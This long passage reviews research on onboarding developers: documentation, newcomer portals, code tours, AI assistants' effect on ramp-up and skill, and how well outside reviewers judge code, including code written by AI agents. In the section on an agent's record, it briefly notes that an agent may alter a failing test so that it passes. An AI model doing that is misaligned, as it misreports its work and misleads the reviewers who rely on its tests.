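Missing documentation is the most obvious problem. Beko's developers said they had very little of it, and a director said that people who knew the business logic and design decisions had left without writing a guide. Experts put off writing documentation because it takes time from their own coding, and answering a question in a chat feels quicker.

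Scattered documents can be almost as bad. One student trying to contribute to an open-source project had nothing to lead him to the correct information, although it existed. He downloaded the wrong code and spent about a third of his available time on it before a colleague noticed.

An outdated document can waste more time than a missing one, because a newcomer may follow it for hours before suspecting it is wrong. An easy precaution is to have each newcomer correct the installation guide while using it. The correction can also serve as their trivial first pull request.

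### A portal for open-source newcomers

*Overcoming Open Source Project Entry Barriers with a Portal for Newcomers* (Steinmacher, Conte and colleagues, 2016) describes FLOSScoach, a website built around the researchers' model of 58 barriers to newcomers. For each project, the site offers a step-by-step path to a first contribution, a list of easy tasks, the skills a newcomer needs, a template for a first message and links to documentation. Most of this material already existed, so the study mainly tests whether organising scattered information helps newcomers.

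The participants were 65 software engineering students at two Brazilian universities. They had a month to fix a bug or build a feature in one of six real projects, including the office software LibreOffice. The researchers ranked them by experience and assigned them alternately to two groups, 31 students with access to the portal and 34 without it. All of them kept diaries and rated their confidence on ten points before and after the assignment.

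The portal helped students get started. The researchers analysed diaries from 19 students without the portal, 12 of whom described uncertainty about how to begin. None of the 24 who used the portal reported feeling lost. Ten of them mentioned the suggested path as a benefit, and eight said the portal helped them find a task.

The portal did not help with the code. Students in both groups struggled to set up the product, understand its structure and find the right place to make a change. These technical problems were the main reason most students failed to deliver a contribution within the month. One user called the portal a good starting point but wrote that "it did not help me with the technical development problems".

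According to the paper's abstract, the portal increased confidence. Scores rose for 17 of the 24 users, but the change in the group's total was not statistically significant. The total for students without the portal fell significantly, and they ended the month less confident than the portal users. So the portal's clearest effect was to prevent a loss of confidence when students ran into trouble. *Increasing the Self Efficacy of Newcomers to Open Source Software Projects*, a companion paper, also reports increased confidence and no sign of fewer technical barriers, but it appears to cover the same students.

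The researchers excluded many students because they wrote too few diary entries, skipped the final questionnaire or contributed something other than code. They kept 77 per cent of the portal group and 56 per cent of the control group. The portal may have caused this difference by making the assignment easier to complete. If the students who gave up were the least confident, the control group lost more of them, and the real gap in confidence was larger than reported. However, the researchers also excluded three students who had access to the portal but said they hadn't used it, which could bias the result in either direction.

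Steinmacher and colleagues studied how students used the portal, how confident they felt and what they thought of it. They did not set out to compare how quickly the two groups finished, so the study can't show that the portal shortens ramp-up.

### How researchers test onboarding tools

People tried FLOSScoach on real projects, but some studies of onboarding tools don't test them with people. Santos, Felizardo and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 such studies in *Software Solutions for Newcomers' Onboarding in Software Projects*. In ten of them, the researchers ran the tool on data without human participants, and in four more they didn't evaluate it at all.

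A test on data might check whether a tool that recommends mentors picks people who have answered similar questions before. Such a test can show that the recommendations are sensible, but a newcomer might ignore them, or the mentor might be too busy to reply. Santos and colleagues call for field experiments that follow people over a longer period.

Most of the tools recommend things such as a project, a first task or a mentor. Six of them recommend projects to join, which doesn't help an employee who already has one. Far fewer help with the code itself. Difficulty finding the right place to make a change came up in 21 of the FLOSScoach diaries, but the review found only one tool, Hipikat (2003), that recommends material relevant to the newcomer's task.

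By the reviewers' count, the 32 tools address 18 of the 58 barriers in the open-source model, and only FLOSScoach addresses missing or scattered documentation. That count is generous because it includes barriers that a tool might reduce, not only those it has reduced in a test. For example, the reviewers credit FLOSScoach with helping newcomers set up their environment and understand the code, but it failed to reduce those problems in its own evaluation.

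### Guided tours through code

LACY is aimed at those problems with code. It produces code tours, which lead a reader through a program step by step, with an explanation next to each highlighted piece of code. Kara and colleagues developed it with Beko after more than 20 meetings with the company's managers and developers.

An expert selects the relevant files and says what the tour is for. A language model then drafts the steps and some quiz questions, and the expert corrects them and adds information the model had no access to, such as the reason for a design or a warning about an unusual case. LACY can also make a tour from a recording of an expert's spoken explanation to a colleague. Newcomers can generate tours without an expert's help.

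The researchers compared expert-guided tours with AI-only tours on Bankhet, a program from 2007 that sends Beko's payments to banks. It has over 30,000 lines of code and no documentation. The experts were the only two engineers who knew the program well, both of whom had become managers. The learners were five developers who might have to maintain it, three of them new hires.

Each learner studied one feature with a guided tour and another with an AI-only tour, in separate sessions of about an hour. The researchers varied the order and swapped the features between learners. After each tour, the learner took a quiz and explained the feature aloud. One expert had prepared the guided tours and quizzes, and the other rated the explanations without knowing which kind of tour the learner had used.

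| Measure | Guided tour | AI-only tour |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz score | 83% | 57% |
| Expert's rating of the explanation | 79% | 76.8% |
| Time to complete the tour | About 25 minutes | About 35 minutes |

The difference in quiz scores is large, but the same expert prepared the quizzes and the guided tours together, so learners who took a guided tour had probably seen the material in the questions. An AI-only tour might have covered other parts of the same feature. The rating of the spoken explanations is the fairer comparison, and it differed by only 2.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance with five learners.

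The time saved is more encouraging, since learners finished the guided tours about ten minutes sooner even though the tours had more steps. But they took the quiz in the same session, so the study doesn't show what they remembered a month later or whether they could change the program safely. The researchers had no existing documentation to compare the tours with and didn't compare them with a live explanation.

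Learners only moderately agreed that an expert's input made a tour more valuable than an AI-only tour (3.4 out of 5). Kara and colleagues suggest that smooth AI explanations can create a false sense of understanding. If they are right, a company that chose between the two kinds of tour by asking newcomers which they liked would undervalue the expert's work.

Making a guided tour took about 30 minutes of an expert's time, compared with 20 for a typical live walkthrough, so a tour saves time from the second learner onwards if the code stays the same. If the expert had to spend 15 minutes updating the tour before each later learner, it would save time only from the fourth. Tours therefore suit old, stable programs best. One tour replaces only a small part of the 10 to 20 hours that senior developers spent on each new hire.

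### The tenth pull request comes sooner with AI

Figures on AI assistants cover many more people but give less information about what they learned. DX's *AI cuts onboarding time in half for new hires in the enterprise* reports that new hires at six multinational companies who used AI daily took 49 days to reach their tenth pull request, compared with 73.5 days for weekly users, 84 for monthly users and 91 for those who used no AI.

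DX sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, including the effects of AI, so it benefits when companies are interested in such figures. More importantly, the new hires were not randomly assigned to use AI or go without it. A newcomer who spends three weeks waiting for access has little reason to use a coding assistant and no way to submit a pull request, so the delay would cause both the low AI use and the late milestone. Teams whose work comes in small, frequent changes may also use AI more.

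Time saved on coding probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Houck and colleagues cite research in which AI assistants cut the time for certain coding tasks by up to 56 per cent, and findings that writing, testing and debugging code take up at most 30 per cent of a developer's day. Cutting all of that time by 56 per cent would save about 17 per cent of the day, which would reduce 91 days to about 76. Newer AI tools may save more, and an assistant can also help with reading code and finding information. But other differences between the groups could explain much of the remaining gap.

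*Developer ramp-up time continues to accelerate with AI* (Reock, 2026) gives newer figures from DX for a random sample of 400 companies. Daily AI users took an average of 33 days to reach their tenth pull request, down from 39 in the last quarter of 2025. These figures include only daily users, so they can't show how much of the improvement is due to AI. Reock also warns that the measure doesn't show the quality of the changes, the rework they cause or how well new hires understand the system.

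Microsoft has reported a larger effect on an earlier milestone. According to Houck and colleagues, an AI onboarding tool called FirstMate reduced the time to a new hire's first pull request by 65 per cent, which they attribute to automating environment set-up, the search for documentation and the introduction to the code. Their explanation is plausible, but they don't report how many people used FirstMate or whom they compared them with.

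### More pull requests without more learning

Newcomers can reach a count-based milestone such as the tenth pull request sooner because they learn faster or because they submit changes more often. DX's figures suggest mainly the second explanation. After onboarding, daily AI users submitted 1.3 changes a week and non-users 0.65. At those rates, ten changes would take daily users about 54 days and non-users about 108. Newcomers in the two groups took 49 and 91 days, so on average they submitted changes slightly faster in their first months than later. If both sets of figures describe similar people, they show no slow start that AI could have shortened.

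Suppose a newcomer learns a project mostly by reading its code, talking to colleagues and seeing what goes wrong, and AI doubles her output without changing how much she learns each week. She would reach her tenth pull request after seven weeks instead of 13, knowing roughly half as much as she would have known after 13. Her manager would conclude that AI had nearly halved her ramp-up time, but she would be ready for important work no sooner than she would have been without AI.

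Comparing newcomers with established colleagues doesn't solve the problem if the two groups use different tools. *Does tenure change how developers benefit from AI tools?* (2025), DX's analysis of 16,301 developers, found that recent hires who used AI daily submitted more pull requests than longer-serving developers who didn't use it. The recent hires had more than caught up by that measure, but they probably didn't know the product better.

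Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes a general gap in the evidence. Usage records show what people produce with AI, but not whether they are getting better at doing the work independently. Fan proposes linking the records to tests of independent ability and randomly varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback.

### A randomised trial with an unfamiliar library

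Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, directly tested what people could do on their own. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude, and Shen did the research in a fellowship programme there. They recruited 52 people who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could see their code and write a complete, correct solution on request.

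Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They first wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions covered finding errors, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

According to Anthropic's summary of the trial, the AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 per cent. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). If both groups' scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who worked without AI would outscore one who used it about 70 per cent of the time. The gap was widest on debugging questions. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how the library fails.

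The AI group was about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. The time limit may hide some of the benefit, because four of the 26 people without AI failed to finish the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster. Several of those without AI had struggled with ordinary Python syntax, so Shen and Tamkin added hints about it for the main trial. Some of the time saved in the pilot may therefore have come from help with general programming problems unrelated to the new library.

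The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups by how they used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
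| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three groups averaged 69 per cent, about the same as those who worked without AI, and the other 12 averaged 33 per cent. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and the more careful or capable ones may have asked better questions. The random assignment shows that having the assistant lowered scores on average, but the difference between these groups doesn't establish that newcomers who ask for explanations lose nothing by using AI, or that a person who delegated would have scored 30 points more by asking questions.

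The trial also differs from a newcomer's first months on a project. It lasted about an hour, and participants knew they should finish as fast as they could, which encouraged them to delegate work to the AI. Trio is a public library already covered in the model's training data, and the tasks involved no colleagues, customers or past decisions. Developers now often use AI agents, which do more of the work than a chat assistant does. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because users don't have to think through their questions. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

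Other studies suggest something similar. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a ten-week experiment from 2024, in which Jošt and colleagues followed 32 students learning React, a tool for building web pages. The students who relied more on AI acquired less skill, though weaker students may have relied on it more because they needed more help. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, and linked them to contests that forbid AI. The results fit the idea that two programmers can produce the same work with AI while one gains much less skill, but this study was also observational.

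These results are a reason to doubt that the earlier tenth pull request DX reported means a shorter ramp-up. They don't show that newcomers who use AI for months end up knowing less about their projects, since those newcomers may spend the time they save learning other things.

A team can check whether a newcomer understands the changes they make with an AI assistant. For each of the first ten pull requests, the newcomer could spend ten minutes explaining the change to a reviewer without the assistant, including what depends on it and how it might fail, which takes less than two hours in total. If the newcomer can't explain most of the changes, the team should disregard the pull request count and look at how the newcomer is using AI.

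### Which parts each remedy speeds up

Very few of these studies measured time, and none followed newcomers until they matched their colleagues on a measure that AI doesn't inflate. The table separates measured time savings from other benefits.

| Part | Time saved in a study | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Access and working environment | FirstMate: 65% less time to the first pull request, design not described | FLOSScoach didn't reduce set-up problems |
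| Tools and procedures | Possibly part of FirstMate's effect | FLOSScoach users knew how to start and kept their confidence |
| Code structure | LACY: guided tours took ten minutes less than AI-only tours, with five learners | Guided tours led to higher quiz scores; in Shen and Tamkin's trial, AI lowered scores on an unfamiliar library |
| Subject matter | None measured separately | Experts can add business rules to a LACY tour |
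| People and past decisions | None measured separately | Experts can add reasons for a design to a LACY tour |
| Recent changes | None | Tours can go out of date like any other document |

A team with limited time should therefore start by automating set-up and putting its procedures in one place, because the benefits are most plausible there and mistakes in the instructions show up quickly. To explain the code's structure, the team can have an expert correct an AI-drafted tour of the few most important operations. One of Beko's directors estimated that only about a fifth of the code handles critical business logic, and said that "AI cannot tell you which 20%". The mentor can spend the time saved explaining past decisions and recent changes, since no tool has yet been shown to replace a colleague for this.

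## How reviewers who do not know a project compare with those who do

An occasional reviewer has to judge changes without much of the knowledge that a newcomer gains over months with a mentor. The most direct evidence on how much this matters comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared outside contractors with the maintainers of one repository at fixing issues and at judging finished fixes.

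### Fixing issues in an unfamiliar repository

Kwa and colleagues measure AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person needs. To see how much that time depends on the person, the researchers took five recent issues from one of METR's own repositories and split one in two because it described two unrelated pieces of work. Maintainers resolved all six as part of their normal work, and contractors attempted four. The contractors were new to the project, but those METR uses for such timings have about five years' relevant experience on average.

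Maintainers then graded the fixes as if they were pull requests. A fix scored 1 if they could merge it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite.

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Extra time | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 76 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.25 |
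| 9-2 (the contractor had a slightly different version) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 64 minutes | 1 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 88 minutes | 0.75 |

The contractors took between about 5.6 and 18.6 times as long as the maintainers.

Issue 1 was little more than an error message. A chart-drawing step had failed because the program tried to save an image to a path that didn't exist, and the likely fix was to create the missing folder. The contractor's fix was as good as the maintainer's but took 76 minutes longer. Some of the extra time probably went on the project's tools, which contractors often didn't know. One question that came up was what DVC was (a program that manages data and runs the steps of an analysis in order).

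Issue 8 was harder, and its one-sentence description said only that the "hierarchical bootstrapping" did not reweight runs. Bootstrapping estimates how uncertain a result is by drawing many random samples from the same data and recalculating the result for each. METR gives a task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks, so a sample with a different mix of tasks presumably needs new weights. A maintainer would know which weights the description meant and why they mattered. The contractor had to work this out, and after nearly two hours handed in a fix that still needed changes. Unfamiliarity therefore added more than 93 minutes of work, because somebody still had to finish the fix.

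Issue 11 involved adding simple comments to ten files. This takes almost no programming skill but requires some idea of what the code is for, which may be why the issue had the largest slowdown of the four.

The extra time was fairly similar in all four cases, at 64 to 93 minutes, although the maintainer's time was four times as long for Issue 8 as for the others. This suggests that the contractors needed a roughly fixed amount of extra time per issue, about 80 minutes. One of the issues that no contractor attempted took a maintainer 235 minutes. A contractor would need a little over five hours for it if the extra time is fixed, but 39 hours if contractors take ten times as long as maintainers. Four issues are too few to tell which is closer, especially as the case for a fixed amount depends on Issue 8, which the contractor didn't finish properly.

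### Judging a finished fix

METR also had both groups score finished fixes, most of them by AI models. Contractors took 8 minutes on average to score a submission, about 2.3 times as long as the 3.5 minutes maintainers took. This gap is much smaller than the one for writing a fix, probably because a submission already shows which files matter and contains a proposed fix, so the reviewer can skip most of the search.

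But the contractors' scores were much less consistent. Kwa and colleagues report correlations of 50 to 60 per cent for contractors and 88 to 91 per cent for maintainers. They don't specify the type of correlation or the number of scorers. Presumably they compared the scores that different people in the same group gave to the same submissions.

In a simple model, each score is the submission's true quality plus a random error, and errors are equally large for everyone in a group. The correlation between two scorers then equals the share of the variation in scores that reflects quality. Random error therefore accounts for 45 per cent of the variation at a correlation of 0.55 and 10 per cent at 0.9.

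Averaging several people's scores removes some of the noise. If two scorers correlate at r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of n scorers as nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). With r at 0.55, it takes about seven contractors to reach a reliability of 0.9. At 8 minutes each, they take a total of 56 minutes on a judgement that one maintainer makes in 3.5. That is 16 times as long, about the same as the contractor's slowdown on Issue 1. Reviewing seems to take an outsider little extra time mainly because a hasty or mistaken judgement takes no longer than a sound one.

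Even seven contractors may not be enough, because the formula assumes that their errors are independent. People who lack the same knowledge tend to make the same mistakes. If none of the seven knows that a tax rule requires a certain rounding, all of them may approve a change that removes it, and their agreement will make the review look reliable.

### How far to trust the comparison

The experiment suggests that unfamiliarity with a project adds less time to a reviewer's work than to an author's, but makes the reviewer's judgement less reliable. Several features of the study could have exaggerated or hidden parts of these effects.

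The time figure is probably too low for an occasional reviewer. The three AI models made 107 attempts at the six issues, 15 to 31 at each, and anyone who scored many attempts at one issue had to understand it only once. If a single contractor scored all 16 attempts at Issue 1 in an average of 8 minutes, the first could have taken an hour and the rest about four and a half minutes each. An occasional reviewer usually sees one attempt per issue, so the hour would be the relevant figure for them. Kwa and colleagues don't report how they divided the work or how scoring times changed between submissions, which would show whether this happened.

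Maintainers also had the unusual advantage of being able to compare each submission with a fix they knew to be right, because they or their colleagues had already fixed these issues. Maintainers would probably be slower and agree less often when reviewing a change for an issue nobody has solved yet.

The experiment used models from 2024 (GPT-4o, o1 and the updated release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and 76 of their 107 attempts were at four issues on which practically every attempt failed. Today's agents are much stronger, so a reviewer now sees fewer hopeless submissions and more that look right but contain one subtle fault. Outsiders may find those harder to judge, but this experiment can't show whether they do. The paper also doesn't report whether the contractors erred by being too strict, which wastes good work, or too lenient, which lets faults into the product.

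The study covers only six issues in one repository, so its exact figures shouldn't be used to plan other projects, but the difference in consistency is large enough to take seriously.

Kwa and colleagues also point out that people who use an AI model have to spend time checking its work. Suppose an agent submits new attempts until one is acceptable, and a share p of its attempts are acceptable. A maintainer who needs 3.5 minutes to check each attempt spends 3.5/p minutes on average. If the maintainer could fix the issue in 20 minutes, using the agent saves time when p is above 17.5 per cent. For a five-minute issue, p has to be above 70 per cent, though this figure is probably too high because easy issues were quicker to score. A contractor who needs 8 minutes to judge a fix and 81 to write one saves time if at least one attempt in ten is acceptable. Contractors therefore gain more time than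 maintainers from reviewing an agent's work, but their judgement is less reliable.

### Familiarity with a file at Microsoft

Research on ordinary code review has far more data. Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015), in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, analysed about 1.5 million review comments from five Microsoft projects. They counted a comment as useful if the developer who wrote the change would have thought the comment improved it.

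To learn what authors find useful, the researchers asked seven developers to rate 145 comments on their own changes. The researchers labelled another 844 themselves and trained a classifier on both sets. The classifier relied mainly on whether the author later changed the code within one line of the comment, and it misclassified about 17 per cent of comments in tests.

Reviewers who had reviewed a file before made useful comments 65 to 71 per cent of the time, depending on the project, compared with 32 to 37 per cent for people reviewing the file for the first time. The share of useful comments rose over roughly the first five reviews of a file and then levelled off at 70 to 80 per cent.

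Having changed the file made less difference, and so did the first year at Microsoft:

| Project | Useful comments: never changed the file | Useful comments: had changed it | Useful comments: new hires | Useful comments: after the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 66% | 74% | 60% | 66% |
| Bing | 60% | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Visual Studio | 66% | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Office | 67% | 72% | 60% | 68% |
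| Exchange | 62% | 63% | No steady trend | No steady trend |

Bosu and colleagues suggest that earlier changes matter less than earlier reviews because many teams let new developers review code before letting them change it. Someone who has never changed a file may therefore have reviewed it several times. Reviewers who had changed a file once also did as well as those who had changed it ten times.

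The gap between first-time and repeat reviewers of a file was at least 28 percentage points, compared with 5 to 10 points for the first year at the company. Much of a reviewer's usefulness therefore seems to come from knowing the particular code. This is encouraging for an occasional reviewer who stays within a few files and can reach five reviews, but less so for someone who sees a different part of a large project each time.

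Some of the gap may come from how teams choose reviewers. Developers are more likely to ask somebody again if the first comments were good, so the people who had done five reviews may have been better reviewers from the start. The researchers compared different people with different levels of experience and did not report how individuals improved.

Questions about how the code works also lower a reviewer's share of useful comments. Code authors at Microsoft didn't find these questions useful because they didn't improve the code. First-time reviewers have more such questions, and asking them may be the most responsible thing they can do, so a low share doesn't prove that their judgement was poor.

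More seriously, the study can't show what reviewers missed. Someone who makes two useful comments and overlooks five faults gets a perfect score. Bird and Bacchelli found in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* that reviews at Microsoft were less about defects than people expected. Bosu and colleagues counted remarks on spelling and indentation as useful, and an outsider can make those remarks as well as anyone. The gap might be wider for faults that only someone who knows the project would notice.

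### A different result from open source

*What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?*, a later study of an open-source project, found no such advantage for reviewers who knew the file. Turzo and Bosu labelled 2,500 comments from Nova, a project in the OpenDev community. They scored each comment from 0 up to about 4.5, using ratings that OpenDev developers gave to comments of different kinds, and used a regression to test 15 possible influences on the score. Neither earlier reviews of the file nor the reviewer's share of its code had a significant association with the score.

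Reviewers who had written more code for the project scored higher, but the effect was small. A reviewer who had submitted ten times as many files as another scored about 0.13 points higher. Reviewers with more of this experience also tended to report fewer nonexistent faults for each real functional fault.

The model explained only 2.6 per cent of the variation in scores, so it is weak evidence that familiarity with a file doesn't matter. Open-source reviewers can often choose what to review and may avoid files they don't understand, which would leave few truly unfamiliar reviewers in the data. The Microsoft results make it hard to believe that familiarity generally has no effect, but the disagreement is a good reason not to apply Microsoft's percentages elsewhere.

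Another result from Nova is more relevant to occasional reviewers. Comments were about 0.36 points less useful for every five years since the reviewer had joined. Turzo and Bosu found many casual contributors who had joined long ago but had made few changes. The regression holds coding experience constant, so a longer membership means the same amount of work spread over more years, much as it is for an occasional reviewer. Forgetting may explain the result, but casual contributors may also care less about the project.

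Defects missed in review would be a better test than comments. Turzo and Bosu cite a study of Mozilla by Kononenko and colleagues, who found that changes had fewer defects after review if the reviewer had more experience with the project. This agrees with the general direction of the METR and Microsoft results, although experienced reviewers may also get different changes to review.

### What a familiar reviewer compares a change with

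Observing reviewers at work helps explain why project knowledge matters. In *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched ten experienced reviewers do 25 real reviews while thinking aloud. The changes ranged from 2 lines to more than 34,000.

The reviewers usually gathered context before inspecting the code, which they did by reading it, testing it or following the discussion. They came to understand the change as an extension of what they already knew about the whole system. They then mentally compared it with the solution they expected and the one they considered ideal.

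An outsider can know what good code looks like in general, but has little basis for expecting a particular solution in this project. For example, an outsider reviewing a change to the billing report may look for the mathematically exact total, while a maintainer looks for the rounding that the tax rule requires. This could also explain why METR's contractors disagreed so much, since each had to come up with their own expectation of what the fix should look like, while maintainers share one.

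The study included no reviewers who were inexperienced or didn't know the project, so this explanation is an inference. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues note that earlier experiments often asked people to review small changes to systems they didn't know, with no real purpose and no author to talk to. Much of what researchers have learned from review experiments may therefore describe outsiders better than maintainers.

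Reviewers most need to know the reason for a change, and they get it mainly from the description that comes with the change, according to research summarised in *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025). Some reviewers in that research also said that a change was easier to understand if they owned the files or knew them very well. A good description can make up for some missing knowledge, but a reviewer has to be able to tell whether it is right. If an AI agent wrote both the code and the description, a mistaken idea of what the project needs will probably appear in both, so the description will still match the code.

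In METR's experiment, contractors often lacked knowledge of tools and techniques. The AI models were strong in these areas but weak on the wider context of the repository. An outsider can therefore ask an AI assistant what bootstrapping is and expect a good answer. Asking it why a team weights its data in a certain way is riskier, since the outsider and the assistant may both lack the relevant knowledge of the project.

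### When not knowing helps

A reasonable argument for outside reviewers is that they may question what experts take for granted. Software managers surveyed by Mehrotra and Berry thought that ignorance of the subject matter helped with inspecting requirements, design documents and test plans, and with identifying security risks. They thought it hindered inspecting code and fixing bugs.

The second half of that answer surprised Berry. He had formed his hypothesis after hearing about a newcomer who started well by fixing bugs, a task he believed an ignorant person would do better. A colleague, Alan Wecker, suggested that ignorance might help with finding a defect but hinder fixing it. If so, it might help reviewers, whose job is closer to finding defects. But the managers had rated code inspection separately, and still thought that ignorance hindered it.

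The interviews add little to this. The two newcomers who had inspected code were both among the four with unsuccessful starts, but at least two of those four had problems unrelated to how well they knew the project. One had a job she wasn't qualified for, and another had to take over a project from a team that didn't want to give it up. Fixing bugs was also among the successful newcomers' activities, contrary to the managers' prediction. The managers' views, though only opinions, are therefore the more informative part of this work.

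Mehrotra and Berry also use "ignorance" in a narrower sense than usual. They assume the newcomer has all the technical skills the task needs and lacks only knowledge of the subject. METR's contractors had to learn the project's tools and code as well, and on Issue 8 they also didn't know the subject, statistics, well enough.

The review data offer some support for using reviewers who work less closely with the author. In all five Microsoft projects, reviewers from other teams made a slightly larger share of useful comments than the author's own teammates, by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. In Nova, comments were slightly less useful when the author and reviewer had often reviewed each other's work. Turzo and Bosu recommend rotating reviewers for this reason. However, the Microsoft reviewers from other teams weren't necessarily unfamiliar with the code. Authors may have invited them for knowledge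 that their own team lacked.

An outsider is also a good test of whether code is clear. The early Google employee who introduced code review there told Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in an interview for *Modern Code Review*, that its main purpose was to make developers write code that others could understand. Somebody who has never seen a function will notice a confusing name that a maintainer who already knows what the function does can easily overlook.

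Google usually has one reviewer for each change. Sadowski and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on other companies and open-source projects, in which two reviewers gave the best balance between defects found and effort. One reviewer may be enough when that person knows the code and the changes are small, as they usually are at Google. If the only reviewer doesn't know the project, nobody else checks for the problems that reviewer can't see. Bosu and colleagues recommend including inexperienced reviewers so that they can learn, together with at least one or two experienced ones.

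Based on the managers' answers, two reviewers could sensibly split the work. The outsider reads the request, the design and the test plan and asks about anything that seems odd, while a maintainer reads the code. If an agent changed the billing report, for example, the outsider might ask why no test covers a customer in another country, and the maintainer would check the rounding.

This works only if the outsider asks and somebody can answer. The programmer who "corrected" the billing total had a fresh view too, but she never asked whether the total was intended.

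## Deciding what an occasional reviewer must learn again

Many teams will want occasional reviewers to judge some changes alone, because maintainers have little time to check the code. Some of the project knowledge these reviewers need lasts once learned, some needs refreshing after each absence, and some is specific to the change under review. Because they don't write changes themselves, they can ignore knowledge that is needed only for writing them.

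### Sorting the six parts

Most of the six parts of project knowledge belong in more than one group, so the sorting below is a judgement. The evidence for it follows.

| Part | Learn once | Refresh after each absence | Learn anew for each change | Leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access and working environment | How to open a change and try it out | Whether the access still works | | A full set-up for writing code |
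| Tools and procedures | | The rules for approving changes, and what the automated tests cover | | Tools and habits for writing code |
| Code structure | The main components and what each is for | | The changed files and the code that depends on them | Details of all other files |
| Subject matter | The rules the product must follow | Rules that have changed | The rule that this change affects | Rules for areas the reviewer never sees |
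| People and past decisions | | Who knows each area now | Why the affected code is the way it is | The history of other areas |
| Recent changes | | Changes in the reviewer's area since the last visit | Unfinished work that overlaps with this change | Everything else the team has merged |

Skipping the full set-up saves a reviewer the most time for the least risk. Some of the IBM newcomers waited two months for a full set-up, and a reviewer can manage without one if the team supplies a running copy of the product that includes the change. A reviewer who can't run the product has to rely on the automated tests, some of which the agent may have written.

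Occasional reviewers should learn the details of the code as they review each change, because nobody knows which files the next change will affect. A reviewer who studies the payment code in March may get a change to the billing report in April. By the time a payment change arrives, the code will be different and the reviewer will remember less of it.

### What an agent adds

A reviewer of an agent's work also has to deal with the agent's instructions, the record of its steps, and its account of the result, none of which a new hire ever faces.

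The agent's instructions include the request for the change and often a context file, which holds standing guidance for agents working on the project. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites research reporting that context files most often cover conventions and architecture. They are therefore a convenient summary for a returning reviewer, who should check them for changes at each visit. But if the context file is wrong, the agent and the reviewer may make the same mistake.

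The record lists the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and the test results. It can be very long, so a reviewer should look for specific things. If an agent changed how the billing report rounds totals but never opened the file that describes the tax rules, the reviewer has good reason to check the rounding by hand. The record can also show whether the agent changed a test that had failed, which may mean it made the test easier to pass.

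The reviewer should probably read the request first, then the code, and the agent's account last, even though the account is the quickest of the three to read. A reviewer who starts with a fluent explanation of the agent's solution may never form their own expectation to compare it with. After reading the account, the reviewer can check its claims, such as "all tests pass", against the record.

### How quickly developers forget code

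For *Do You Remember This Source Code?* (2018), Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues asked open-source developers how well they still knew a file they had worked on. They invited 722 people from ten projects and kept 60 of the 78 responses, excluding, among others, people who badly misjudged the file's length or the date they had last edited it. Without looking at the file, participants rated their familiarity with it from 1 (they barely knew its purpose) to 9 (they knew its purpose, use and structure).

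The researchers compared the answers with a forgetting curve that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described in 1885:

**R = e^(−t/s)**

R is the share a person still remembers, t is the number of days since they last worked on the material, and s is their memory strength, also in days. After s days, 37 per cent remains. Among the 27 participants who had changed their file on only one day, the median memory strength was 65 days. With that memory strength, people lose half their familiarity in about 45 days (65 × ln 2).

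The curve did not fit the other participants, because many people who had changed a file repeatedly still knew it well months later. Familiarity correlated with the number of days on which a person had changed the file (0.67) and the share of its lines they had written (0.55), but hardly at all with how closely they followed other people's changes to it (0.04). Krüger and colleagues suggest that some participants may only have read notifications. Subscribing an occasional reviewer to every notification is therefore unlikely to replace a refresher.

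The 45-day figure may be too short. The calculation assumes that everyone knew the whole file on the day they last changed it, but somebody who edited ten lines of a colleague's 500-line file may never have known the rest, and the formula counts that as forgetting. The ratings were also self-assessments, and the researchers derived the 65 days from the same answers they then compared with the curve. The study did not count reviewing as practice, although reading a file closely probably refreshes the reader's memory.

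### What people remember longest

In *What Developers (Care to) Recall*, Krüger and Hebig asked 17 experienced developers to answer questions about their own systems without looking at the code, then checked the answers with them. On average, 80 per cent of their answers were correct. They averaged at least 79 per cent on each question about the architecture, and also did well on what a file was for and what data it changed. They scored only 55 to 75 per cent on details of single functions, such as what information a function needs.

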